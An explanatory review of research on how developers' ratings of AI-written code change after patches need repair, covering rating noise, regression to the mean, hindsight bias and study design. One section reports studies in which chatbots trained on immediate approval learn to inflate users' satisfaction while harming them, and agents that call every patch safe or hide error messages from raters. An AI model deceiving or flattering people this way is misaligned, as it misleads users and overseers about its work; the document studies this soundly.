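Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agent-written code, and Sawada and colleagues found that they made 83%. But Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote a pull request also made 69.6% of the follow-up fixes, and *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* reports that agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agent-written lines.

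The first two studies counted every kind of change, while the other two figures cover only fixes. Rahman and colleagues think this probably explains why their results differ from those of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. But their own data give this little support, because a smaller share of agents' changes than of people's were fixes. The 182-project study also continued into 2026, by which time developers may have been giving agents more of the repairs.

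Even when a person does the repair, it could easily be someone other than the person who accepted the patch, because the 182 projects averaged 70 human contributors each. None of these counts shows how often that happened.

If a colleague spends 16 hours repairing patch A, the developer who accepted it may never hear about the repair, and her second rating will be based on nothing new. The colleague knows exactly how much work the repair took but never rated the patch at delivery. A study therefore has to tell the developer what happened, including how many hours the repair took and who spent them. If she still likes patch A, she may not mind repair work that fell on someone else, which makes it hard to infer how she weighs future repair work of her own.

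If an agent makes the repair, work that would have taken the developer 16 hours might take her half an hour to request and review. The second rating should reflect the time people actually spent.

### When to ask again

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* reports that fixes accumulated fastest in the first few weeks after merging. A follow-up after a month would therefore catch many problems but miss late ones like patch A's.

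A short follow-up can also bias a comparison between AI and human code. Rahman and colleagues found that about 11% of lines from supervised agents had changed within 30 days, and 20% by the end of a follow-up that lasted at least five months. For human-written lines, the figures were 10% and 25%. A 30-day study would therefore have caught more than half of the recorded changes to the agents' code but only 38% of those to human code. The agents' code looked slightly worse at first and slightly better after about two months, although these differences could have been due to chance.

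Asking for a second rating within days has a different problem, which is that the developer may have learned nothing new. When Devin changed its own code, it typically did so 2.8 days after the merge. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 of these changes and found that 14 continued the original work or moved on to the next in a series of similar tasks. A developer who hears about such a change learns that the job was unfinished, which she may have known when she accepted the first part.

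Researchers could instead wait for an event, such as the repair of patch A, and ask the developer to rate the patch again soon afterward. On the same day, they should ask her to rate a control of the same age, such as patch C. Otherwise the patches that had problems would also differ from the controls in how long ago she first rated them. The study also needs a final date on which everyone rates the remaining patches, or patches that neither broke nor served as controls would get no second rating.

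Researchers should choose the patches before looking at what happened to them, and follow each one for the same length of time. At the 4.5% fix rate that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, a study would need ratings at delivery for about 1,100 patches to end up with 50 that needed a fix within 30 days.

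## Telling a reversal from an unreliable rating

Suppose the developer rates both patches in January, learns nothing more about either, and reverses her preference when she rates them again in April. People change their answers like this quite often, and until researchers know how often, they can't attribute a reversal that follows a repair to the repair. The usual measure is test-retest agreement, the share of judgements that stay the same when a person repeats them without new information.

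### How often verdicts flip on their own

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the test most like the choice between two patches. It studied whether people like chatbot answers that use personal information about them. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

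| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The answers were identical both times, yet the original preference disappeared in almost a third of the pairs.

Fairly modest errors can produce this result. Suppose each person really does prefer one answer but picks the wrong one 20% of the time, independently on each occasion. The two judgements match when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement is

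$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68.$$

An error rate of 20% produces a flip rate of 32% because either judgement can be wrong. By the same calculation, people made errors in about 29% of the slight preferences and 15% of the strong ones.

The 68% agreement could also arise if people have a firm preference in 36% of the pairs and choose at random in the other 64% (0.36 plus half of 0.64). A third round of judgements wouldn't separate the two accounts, since both predict that all three answers would match 52% of the time.

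Some raters seem to have no real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" followed by a greeting and an offer of help, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them. Because they looked only at inconsistent cases, these numbers don't show how common the problem is. The researchers also expect people to rate more consistently when one output is clearly better, such as when one patch fixes the bug and the other doesn't.

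The 68% figure seems to count anyone who answered "about the same" the second time as disagreeing, although they hadn't switched sides, because all 75 pairs started with a preference for one side. If ties were as common in the repeat test as in the main study, where they were 18% of judgements, they would make up 13 or 14 of the 24 disagreements. The sample is also small. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the data would fit a true agreement rate anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the gap between slight and strong preferences could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

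Other repeat tests give similar figures, though. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label short texts, for example as offensive or not, and then label them again two weeks later. People gave the same label 74.2% of the time, only slightly more often than they agreed with one another (66.7%). The researchers had picked texts that earlier labellers disagreed about, so consistency would probably have been higher on ordinary texts.

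Individual self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, which is little more variation than chance would produce with 200 texts per person, so removing a few careless people would not have solved the problem. Few researchers check how well people agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported it.

Flips can also leave the average almost unchanged. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used hidden repeats to test two people who were labelling passages from research papers. One kept 61 of 80 labels and the other kept 67. The first person changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, so the number of passages labelled annoying fell by only one.

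### Why some repeat tests look better

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings that look far steadier. Eight people rated how similar two chatbot answers were, from 1 to 5, and each rated three pairs again with the left and right answers swapped. No rating changed by more than one point.

Part of the contrast comes from how the two teams count. Only 16 of the 24 repeated ratings of overall similarity were identical. With the developer's cut-off of 5, a one-point drop from 5 to 4 changes a patch from accepted to rejected. On the scale in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a single step from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a disagreement.

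The time between ratings probably matters too. Qiu and colleagues repeated each pair in the same sitting, at least 12 items after its first appearance, which gives raters little time to change and may let them remember their answer. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies that varied the gap, one from minutes to days and the other from one week to a month. In both, people became less consistent as the gap grew.

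The questions also differ. Two people can point to the headings and lists that make answers look alike, but a preference depends on what the reader wants that day. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributes. The developer's safest assumption is that a flip rate from a three-day test is too low to use for a three-month follow-up.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) suggests a consistency check that needs no second session. If the developer prefers patch A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C. A researcher can ask about all three pairs at delivery and count how often the answers are circular.

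This check is weak when raters can't call a tie. Three choices have eight possible outcomes, and only two are circular, so someone choosing at random would look consistent 75% of the time, compared with 84% for someone with a real order of preference and a 20% error rate. Amidei also warns that the check works badly for broad criteria such as overall quality, because a rater may judge one pair on correctness and the next on readability.

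### The same work estimated twice

Hours of work are a definite quantity, so developers estimating them might be expected to be more consistent than people comparing chatbot answers. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) had seven experienced software professionals each estimate, over three sessions, how long 60 changes to a web-based system would take. Six of the tasks appeared twice, one or two months apart, mixed in with the others so that nobody would recognise them.

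The higher estimate was on average 71% above the lower one, with a median of 50%. One person estimated 80 hours for a task and later estimated 30 for the same task. Of the 42 repeated estimates, 18 rose, 17 fell and 7 stayed the same, so there was no general drift up or down.

Differences this large are enough to change the choice between the patches. With a 25% chance of a 16-hour repair, patch A saves an average of 6 hours and patch B saves 5. If the developer re-estimates the repair on another day at 24 hours, 50% more, patch A saves an average of only 4 hours and patch B wins, even though she has learned nothing about either patch.

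A changed answer isn't always a mistake, because the rater may have become more skilled. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label techniques of social influence before and after a long labelling project. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44 (0.51 for experts and 0.39 for others). The paper notes that perfect agreement would have ruled out any increase in competence. The developer may likewise have become better at reading code by April, but that would also change her rating of patch C, the control she has heard nothing about.

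### Why high ratings fall

Outputs that get very high ratings tend to get lower ones the second time, and outputs with very low ratings tend to rise. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens because a rating is partly luck. Of the patches a developer scored 5 out of 5, she rated more in a generous mood than in a harsh one, and she is unlikely to be in the same mood for all of them the second time.

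If the ratings have the same mean $m$ and the same spread both times, and a correlation of $r$ between the two, then outputs first rated $x$ will on average be rated about

$$m + r(x - m)$$

on repeat. With a mean of 3 and a correlation of 0.6, outputs that first got a 5 will average $3 + 0.6 \times 2 = 4.2$. Outputs that first got a 1 will average 1.8.

A researcher who follows up only the best-rated patches should therefore expect ratings to drop by 0.8 points even if none of the patches breaks. That is twice the fall in trust that Gebreegziabher and colleagues saw among chatbot users, and about three quarters of the fall in the simulated shop. Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for those two results, because neither study chose answers for their high first scores, but it is a serious problem for any study that follows only the patches developers accepted.

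This is why control outputs need the same starting scores as the outputs they're compared with. If the patches that broke started at 5 and the controls started at 3, the controls' average score wouldn't change, and the researcher would attribute the broken patches' whole 0.8-point drop to the repairs.

Matching the first scores may still leave a small error. Suppose developers already had some doubts about the kind of patch that later breaks, and rated such patches 2.5 on average. With the same correlation, those that happened to get a 5 would fall to 4.0 on repeat instead of 4.2, even if no one had heard about a repair. To avoid this error, a researcher can take the patches that broke and randomly assign their developers to hear the news either just before or just after the second rating. The two groups of patches then differ on average only in what the developer knows when rating them again.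 This works only if the developer didn't make the repair herself.

### Disappointment after picking the best

When someone chooses the output with the highest rating, it will usually turn out worse than expected, even if the ratings for all the outputs are correct on average, because the highest rating tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose two patches would each save 6 hours, and a developer's estimates of the savings are unbiased but have a standard deviation of 4 hours. The higher of her two estimates will average $6 + 0.56 \times 4$, or about 8.3 hours. If she picks that patch, it will save 6 hours, on average 2.3 fewer than she expected. If she asks a coding agent for ten such patches and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 12.2 hours, twice what the patch will save. Agents make extra drafts easy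 to get, so developers may run into this problem more often than they used to.

In this example, the developer is right to lower her score because she has learned something real about the patch. But the drop doesn't show that she is generally too optimistic about AI code. Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards the average for its kind before choosing, the same adjustment that turned a 5 into a 4.2.

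Control outputs don't remove the optimizer's curse. If the developer overrates patch C because she misread the code, she may misread it again in April and give it the same score, since nothing has exposed the mistake. A better check is to follow the patches she rejected as well. If her estimates are unbiased, the pleasant and unpleasant surprises should cancel out across accepted and rejected patches together. Rejected patches usually aren't used, but when two patches look about equally good, a team could pick one at random to use.

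Psychologists ran into a related problem with the "free-choice paradigm", an experiment from the 1950s. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's tends to fall, and psychologists took this as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more.

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose the developer's settled opinion is worth an 8 for patch A and a 6 for patch B, but she happens to give both a 7 the first time. When she has to choose, she will probably take patch A because she does like it more. Her next ratings will average 8 and 6, and the new gap will look like an effect of choosing. Chen and Risen also had people rate everything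 twice before choosing. Between the two ratings, the items they later chose still gained on the items they later rejected, which the choice couldn't have caused because it hadn't happened yet.

So a researcher can't treat the first ratings as the developer's true opinion and every later difference as a change of mind. Sorting the patches by which ones she chose adds information that the first ratings lacked, so the control pairs should go through the same steps as the others, including the choice.

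### Subtracting the control flips

Suppose developers choose one patch from each of many pairs. If preferences later flip in 50% of the pairs whose chosen patch needed a repair and in 32% of the control pairs, the excess flip rate is 18 percentage points.

The excess understates how many developers really changed their minds, because errors can hide a reversal as well as imitate one. If errors are equally common in both groups and a share $s$ of the preferences really reversed, the observed flip rate is

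$$0.32(1 - s) + 0.68s = 0.32 + 0.36s.$$

An observed rate of 50% therefore means that $s$ is 0.5, so half of the preferences really reversed. If a quarter had reversed, the observed rate would be 41%, only 9 points above the controls. These figures assume that the developer has to pick one of the two patches.

Subtraction works for groups but can't show whether any one person's preference has changed. When a quarter of preferences really reverse, only about 41% of observed flips come from people whose preference has changed. If the developer says in April that she now prefers patch B, the odds are slightly against a real change of mind, unless she can explain it or gives the same answer a week later.

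How many pairs does such a study need? With flip rates of $p_1 = 0.50$ and $p_2 = 0.32$, and an average of $\bar p = 0.41$, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 116$$

pairs in each group. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting 41% against 32% would take about 450 pairs in each group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

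The formula treats every pair as independent, but one developer will usually judge several. If each developer judges eight pairs and the correlation between flips by the same developer is 0.1, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of $1 + 7 \times 0.1 = 1.7$, to about 197 pairs from 25 developers in each group. Having every developer judge both kinds of pair would reduce this number, because each developer's flips on one kind could be compared with their flips on the other. The study must also recruit more developers than it needs, because some won't come back.

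Finding enough repairs will probably be harder than finding enough developers. At the 4.5% fix rate that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, a study would need about 2,600 pairs at delivery to get 116 with a repair.

Researchers can reduce the noise in those pairs by asking for the same judgement again a few days after delivery, before anything has gone wrong, and keeping only the pairs where the developer gives the same answer. With a 20% error rate, her preference is then correct about 94% of the time instead of 80%, and the share of control pairs that flip at the next rating falls from 32% to about 24%. This method requires an extra session and discards about a third of the pairs, and the results no longer apply to choices the developer found difficult.

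## Reversals caused by new information

Once the developer knows whether patch A broke, she may change her verdict simply because she no longer has to guess, even if her original guess was careful.

### Raters look ahead

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge work partly by imagining how it will turn out. Someone comparing two unfinished attempts at a problem will prefer the one she expects to end well, even if neither has achieved anything yet, and may switch if she imagines a worse ending. Kim and colleagues draw on psychological research for this claim and report that models trained on this assumption do better on tests of mathematics and human preference. However, these test results are only indirect evidence of what raters were thinking.

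In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026), experienced advice-givers ranked chatbot replies to personal problems both by what the person seeking advice would want now and by what would help that person make progress, even if it was less comforting. In one study, 159 raters expected a retrained model to give more longer-term help than the original, but rated the two about equally on immediate preference. People can evidently separate the two judgements when asked, but an ordinary thumbs-up combines them in unknown proportions.

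Kumar and colleagues didn't follow up the people seeking advice, so their longer-term ranking is a forecast that nobody has checked.

### Good forecasts still produce reversals

Suppose the developer knows that patch A has a 25% chance of needing the repair. She is right to prefer it, because it saves 6 hours on average and patch B saves 5. But if patch A breaks, she will wish she had chosen patch B.

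If 100 developers make this choice, about 25 will reverse their preference, although all 100 chose well. The average value of patch A after everyone knows the outcome is

$$0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times (-6) = 6 \text{ hours},$$

exactly what they expected.

The table compares them with developers who guess wrong. The true repair chance is 25% in every row, and everyone eventually learns what happened to patch A, even if they preferred patch B.

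| Guessed chance of repair | Expected value of A | First preference | Share who reverse | Average value of A later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.4 hours | A | 25% | 6 hours |
| 25% | 6 hours | A | 25% | 6 hours |
| 40% | 3.6 hours | B | 75% | 6 hours |

The overoptimistic developers in the top row reverse exactly as often as the accurate ones, because both groups reverse whenever patch A breaks. We can tell the groups apart by comparing averages instead of counting reversals, since patch A turns out 2.4 hours worse on average than the overoptimistic developers expected.

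### The averaging test

If people forecast accurately and use the same scale both times, their later ratings should equal their earlier ones on average. *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, gives the rule for beliefs. The average of a person's possible later beliefs should equal their current belief. If the developer can predict in January that she will think less of patch A in April, she should already think less of it.

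A systematic fall in ratings therefore needs an explanation. Overoptimism is one possibility, but a researcher has to rule out several others before accepting it.

The follow-up must include the patches that held. If it covers only the patches that broke, the average value of patch A falls from 6 hours to −6 hours, even if every forecast was perfect.

Bad luck can also lower an average. The value of a single patch A has a mean of 6 hours and a standard deviation of about 6.9, so the average over 100 patches would normally fall within about 1.4 hours of 6. This assumes the patches break independently. If they all depend on the same outside library, one bad update could break them together, and the 100 patches would provide little more information than one.

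Some developers may also rate a patch by its most likely result instead of its average result. Patch A will probably hold, so a developer who does this values it at 10 hours. Her later ratings will average 6 hours, which is 4 lower, even though she knew the chance of a repair was exactly 25%.

Finally, raters' standards may shift. One participant in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily chatbots affirm their users, and more critical as a result. If raters become stricter in this way, their scores can fall even when the work has no bad outcome.

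*Martingale Score* also uses a more detailed test of whether the earlier belief predicts the size of a change. That test is risky with human ratings. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that, through regression to the mean, noise in stated beliefs can make a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact. The overall average is safer because random errors cancel out, provided nobody chose the outputs for their high first scores.

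In the simulated shop, the immediate-feedback model failed the averaging test and the hindsight model passed it, even though some of the hindsight model's buyers returned their items. Liang and colleagues describe the first rating as immediate satisfaction and the second as long-term satisfaction, so the two may not share a scale. But users of both models gave both kinds of rating, and only the immediate-feedback model's average fell, so the change of question is unlikely to explain the fall.

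### How an AI could raise expectations

Liang and colleagues have a theory of why people might be systematically overoptimistic about AI work, which is that training on delivery-time ratings rewards the AI for making them so. The theory compares two values, which in slightly simplified form are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_{\text{user}}}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_{\text{model}}}[U(s)].$$

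Here $s$ is the state of the world when the conversation ends, such as whether patch A contains a hidden bug, and $U(s)$ is the benefit the user can expect from then on. The foresight value averages this benefit using the user's probabilities for $s$. The hindsight value instead uses probabilities from a "world model", an AI system that predicts outcomes. Both discount later benefits at the same rate, so any gap between them comes from the difference in probabilities, not from impatience.

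Patch A has a foresight value of $10 - 16q$, where $q$ is the developer's guess at the chance of repair, and a hindsight value of $10 - 16w$, where $w$ is the world model's guess. Despite its name, the hindsight value is also a forecast, whereas a rating given after the consequences depends on the one outcome that happened.

An AI can raise the foresight value by making the user too hopeful. The world model doesn't take the conversation as input, so a misleading answer can change what the user does next, but not the predicted consequences of that action. An AI trained on those predictions therefore gains nothing by distorting the user's expectations.

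Liang and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, to act as a shop's chatbot while another AI played the customers. Satisfaction is scored from −1 to 1, and benefit is scored as it was for the human shoppers.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Benefit to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after an outcome simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
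| Ratings after an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit fell, as the theory predicts. The same happened when the chatbots recommended restaurants or online courses. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, reports that training on immediate approval makes models more indifferent to truth. But it tested models from the original study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

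### Can users be misled for long?

The theory holds only if users' expectations rise when the AI's answers sound better. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using general-knowledge and exam questions. Participants read a chatbot's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Their estimates were too high, and longer explanations raised them even when the answers were no more accurate.

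The size of the overestimate probably doesn't carry over to everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions the chatbots were unsure about, and the chatbots got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to more reliable answers would expect too much. The models are also old, and most participants weren't experts in the subjects. The effect of length is more convincing because the researchers varied the length themselves.

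For overoptimism to persist, users must also misunderstand how the AI behaves. Suppose the developer believes her coding agent calls 90% of sound patches safe, and 30% of patches that will break. If 25% of patches break, she expects to see "safe" on 75% of them. When she sees it, she estimates a 10% chance that the patch will need repair, and when she sees a warning, 70%. Weighted by how often she expects each message, these estimates average 25%, which matches the share of patches that break.

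Now suppose training has taught the agent to call every patch safe. Her belief is 10% every time, although a quarter of the patches still break. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) derives how far average beliefs drift when someone's model of a source is wrong. The paper is about people who only partly trust a source, but the algebra is the same for someone who trusts it too much. With two possible messages, the drift is the error in how often she expects to see "safe", multiplied by the difference the message makes to her belief:

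$$(100\% - 75\%) \times (10\% - 70\%) = -15 \text{ percentage points.}$$

She therefore values patch A at 8.4 hours instead of 6.

Once she realises that the agent calls everything safe, she will ignore the message and go back to 25%. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) generalise this point to raters who see only part of an AI's work, such as a user who can't tell that an agent has hidden the error messages from a failed installation. In most of their analysis, training on such ratings can reward the hiding. But if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the AI behaves, her ratings are right on average, even if she sees none of the work.

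Lang and colleagues rightly call that case unrealistic. An experienced developer can approach it by tracking how often her agent's patches break, but she may never hear about repairs that colleagues make, and her record goes out of date whenever the company replaces the model. So the theory of Liang and colleagues applies best to new users, new models and problems that fall on somebody else.

### What simulated outcomes leave out

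Liang and colleagues claim that hindsight training works even when the world model makes mistakes, because the AI can't benefit from making those mistakes worse. Their claim is supported by the chatbot trained on its own model's simulations, which did nearly as well as the one trained with the larger model. But the experiment used a hidden table of product features to determine whether each purchase met the customer's requirement, and no such table exists for the future effects of a patch.

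A world model that predicts a 10% chance that patch A will need repair, when the real chance is 50%, will wrongly rank it above patch B, just as an overoptimistic developer would. Training on these predictions would no longer reward the agent for flattering descriptions, but would reward it for writing patches like A. Using the same model to write the code and predict its bugs is especially risky because it may miss the same bugs in both tasks.

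A later rating can also miss a poor recommendation when the customer sees the outcome only for the item they bought. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues report, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. A follow-up would confirm that the racks adjust, so the customer would have no reason to complain. Similarly, a developer who gets a sound patch from her agent won't regret it if she never learns that a better one was available.

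Using real outcomes avoids the first problem because nobody has to predict them, but it solves the second only if the researcher also tells the developer what happened to the patch she turned down.

### Ask for the forecast at delivery

At delivery, researchers can ask the developer how likely patch A is to need a repair within six months and how many hours the repair would take, instead of inferring her guess from her rating. They can then compare her answers with what happens. In a trial of AI tools, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, similarly collected forecasts from developers and outside experts to compare with the observed results (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

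Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, about a quarter of the patches given a 25% chance of needing repair actually need it. Suppose developers give 200 patches like A an average chance of 10%, and 50 of them need repair. If the patches are independent, chance would typically shift the observed 25% by about 3 percentage points, so the developers were clearly too optimistic. Such errors are much harder to detect when repairs are rare. At the 4.5% fix rate found by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 200 patches would produce about nine fixes, too few to show that a forecast of 3% was too low.

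The question about size also matters. A developer who correctly puts the chance at 25% but expects the repair to take 16 hours, when the average is 24, will value patch A at 6 hours instead of 4.

An evaluator can also use these answers to predict how far ratings should fall. If the developers value patch A in hours saved, and they forecast 10% when the true figure is 25%, their valuations should fall by 2.4 hours on average. If their valuations fall from 8.4 hours to 4, overoptimism explains 2.4 of the 4.4 hours and something else must explain the other 2. If their forecasts were accurate and their ratings fell anyway, overoptimism explains none of the fall. They may have rated the patch by its most likely result, or knowing the outcome may have distorted their second judgement.

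Average forecasts can hide errors in opposite directions. If half the developers say 5% and half say 45%, their average matches a true rate of 25%. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses a test by the economists Augenblick and Rabin that can detect such errors. The test compares the average squared change in people's beliefs with the average reduction in their uncertainty, which is $q(1-q)$ for a forecast of $q$. Once everyone knows whether the patch broke, no uncertainty remains, so for accurate forecasters the squared change should equal the starting uncertainty on average. Here the squared change averages about 0.23 and the starting uncertainty 0.15, so beliefs moved too much. Random noise in the stated probabilities also adds movement, so the researcher needs to measure that noise by repeating questions.

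Asking developers to forecast repairs may change their ratings, because a developer who has just estimated a 16-hour repair is likely to be more cautious about patch A. The researcher can check for this by asking only a random half of the developers for forecasts and comparing the two halves' ratings at delivery.

### Show some people the outcome at once

Asking raters to forecast the outcome shows how much of a fall in their ratings comes from wrong expectations. To find out whether the delay also matters, the researcher needs people who learn the same outcome without waiting.

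Researchers can't show the developer in January a repair that will happen in April, but they can use older patches from projects she doesn't know, whose later history is already on record. Every developer first rates these patches without seeing that history. A random half learn the outcome within minutes, and the other half learn it three months later. Each group rates the patches again right after learning the outcome. If the two groups' second ratings match, the delay itself didn't affect them.

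Both groups also need control outputs, so that the researcher can subtract any drift in standards over the three months.

The ratings also have to match closely enough to rule out a meaningful effect. A difference of 0.2 points that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence that they match if the confidence interval runs from −1 to 1.4. The experiment tests the effect of learning the outcome later, not of living through it, because participants only read that a stranger's patch took 16 hours to repair and didn't lose two working days to it themselves. Hindsight and outcome bias could affect both groups equally, since everyone knows the outcome by the second rating.

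The buyers in the simulated shop learned the truth about their purchases within minutes, so they were in effect an immediate-disclosure group. The immediate-feedback model's average rating still fell by more than a point. The news about the purchase is therefore enough to explain a fall of that size, even without a long delay. Testing whether a three-month wait would have made the fall larger or smaller would require a second group of buyers who learned the truth later.

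## Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the second rating

Knowing how things turned out can distort a rating given after the consequences in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable, or more firmly predicted, than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem better or worse because of a result that nobody could have known at the time. Whether a changed rating shows either bias depends on the question the researcher asked.

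### Three questions about patch A

Suppose patch A had a 25% chance of needing the 16-hour repair. The developer knew this, chose patch A over patch B, and was unlucky. In April, a researcher could ask her any of three questions.

| Question | Answer without bias | Bias it invites |
|---|---|---|
| "What is this worth to you now?" | It cost her 6 hours overall, so patch B would have been better | Neither |
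| "Was it good work given what could be known then?" | Yes, because it saved 6 hours on average and patch B saved 5 | Outcome bias |
| "What did you expect then?" | A 25% chance of a repair | Hindsight bias |

If she switches to patch B when answering the first question, she is only reporting what happened. Switching when answering the second question is a mistake, unless she learned something from the repair about how well the agent had done its work. A request to "rate this patch again" leaves her to decide which question she is answering, so two developers with identical opinions could give patch A a 2 and an 8.

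Even the first question needs careful wording. Patch A works once it has been repaired, so she could truthfully answer that it is worth as much as ever and leave out the 16 hours. It would be safer to ask how many hours the patch has saved or lost her in total since delivery.

The right answer to the second question depends on why patch A broke. If the agent made a coding mistake that a careful reader could have found, the work was already poor in January and a lower score is fair. If an outside library changed without warning, the patch was as good in January as she thought. Researchers need to establish why a patch needed repair before they call a lower score biased.

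*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) similarly distinguishes judgements about the past from plans for the future. The developer is right to be warier of patches like A from now on. She makes a mistake only if she uses what she learned in April to criticise her choice in January.

### Measuring a shift in memory

Psychologists study hindsight bias with two kinds of experiment. In the memory design, people make a judgement, learn the outcome, and then try to recall their original judgement. For example, the developer says in January that patch A has a 10% chance of needing repair, learns in April that it broke, and recalls having said 30%. In the hypothetical design, one group judges without knowing the outcome, and a second group learns the outcome but tries to answer as if they hadn't.

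The memory design compares people with themselves, so it suits a study that asks the same developer twice. Roese and Vohs measure the bias as the plain difference between the two estimates, which is 20 percentage points here. A shift index divides this difference by how far the estimate could have moved towards the outcome:

$$\frac{\text{recalled} - \text{original}}{\text{outcome} - \text{original}} = \frac{30 - 10}{100 - 10} \approx 22\%.$$

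The outcome counts as 100% if patch A broke and 0% if it held. The developer's recalled estimate has therefore moved 22% of the way from her original estimate to 100%. If she had first said 60% and later recalled 80%, the same 20-point shift would have covered half the distance.

The index is unreliable when the first estimate was already close to the outcome. A developer who said 98% and recalls 96% has an index of −100%, which more than cancels out four colleagues with indexes of 22% each. For a group of patches that all broke, dividing the average shift by the average distance to 100% works better.

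Ordinary forgetting can also look like hindsight bias. Nobody can recall a forecast below 0%, so people who said 10% and have forgotten it have much more room to guess too high than too low. Researchers can measure this effect by also asking people to recall their forecasts for control patches. If people recall 10% forecasts for the controls as 16% on average, only 14 of the developer's 20 points need another explanation.

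A shift of this size can change which patch seems better. At a 10% repair chance, patch A is worth 8.4 hours, but at 30% it is worth only 5.2, barely more than patch B. If she recalled saying 35%, patch A would seem to have been worth 4.4 hours in January, less than patch B, and she would seem to have chosen it against her own forecast. A researcher who relied on her memory might conclude that she had been impatient, when she had been too optimistic.

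### How a war ended

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the 1975 paper that began this line of research, Fischhoff (2003) gave people short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Each description came with four possible endings. He told one group nothing about the ending and told each of four other groups that a different ending was the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the description.

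People who didn't know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among people who believed the British had won. Similarly, people who wrongly believed the Gurkas had won put the chance of a Gurka victory at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who didn't know the ending.

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with four endings each. In all 24 comparisons, people thought an ending was more likely if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. Since the four probabilities had to add up to 100%, the average starting estimate was 25%, so estimates moved about 14% of the way from there to 100%.

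The endings also changed which facts people considered important. The description mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after "sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, people who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78 on average, and people who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.11. Similarly, a line of code that the developer skimmed in January might look like an obvious warning once she knows that patch A broke.

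Fischhoff acknowledges that some of this could be sensible learning. Someone who hears that the Gurkas won may reasonably raise their estimate of how strong such armies were. But in a second experiment, he told people the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still overestimated what they would have known. Learning can't justify this error, because the question was about what they would have thought before they learned the outcome.

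### "I said it", "it had to happen" and "I knew it"

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components. *Memory distortion* is misremembering an earlier judgement, such as recalling a 10% forecast as 30%. *Inevitability* is the belief that the outcome had to happen. *Foreseeability* is people's belief that they could have predicted it themselves.

Each component needs its own question because one can occur without the others. The developer might correctly recall saying 10% and still insist that patch A was always going to break. A researcher who asked only about her forecast would find no hindsight bias. However, Roese and Vohs say there is still little experimental evidence for separating the components this way.

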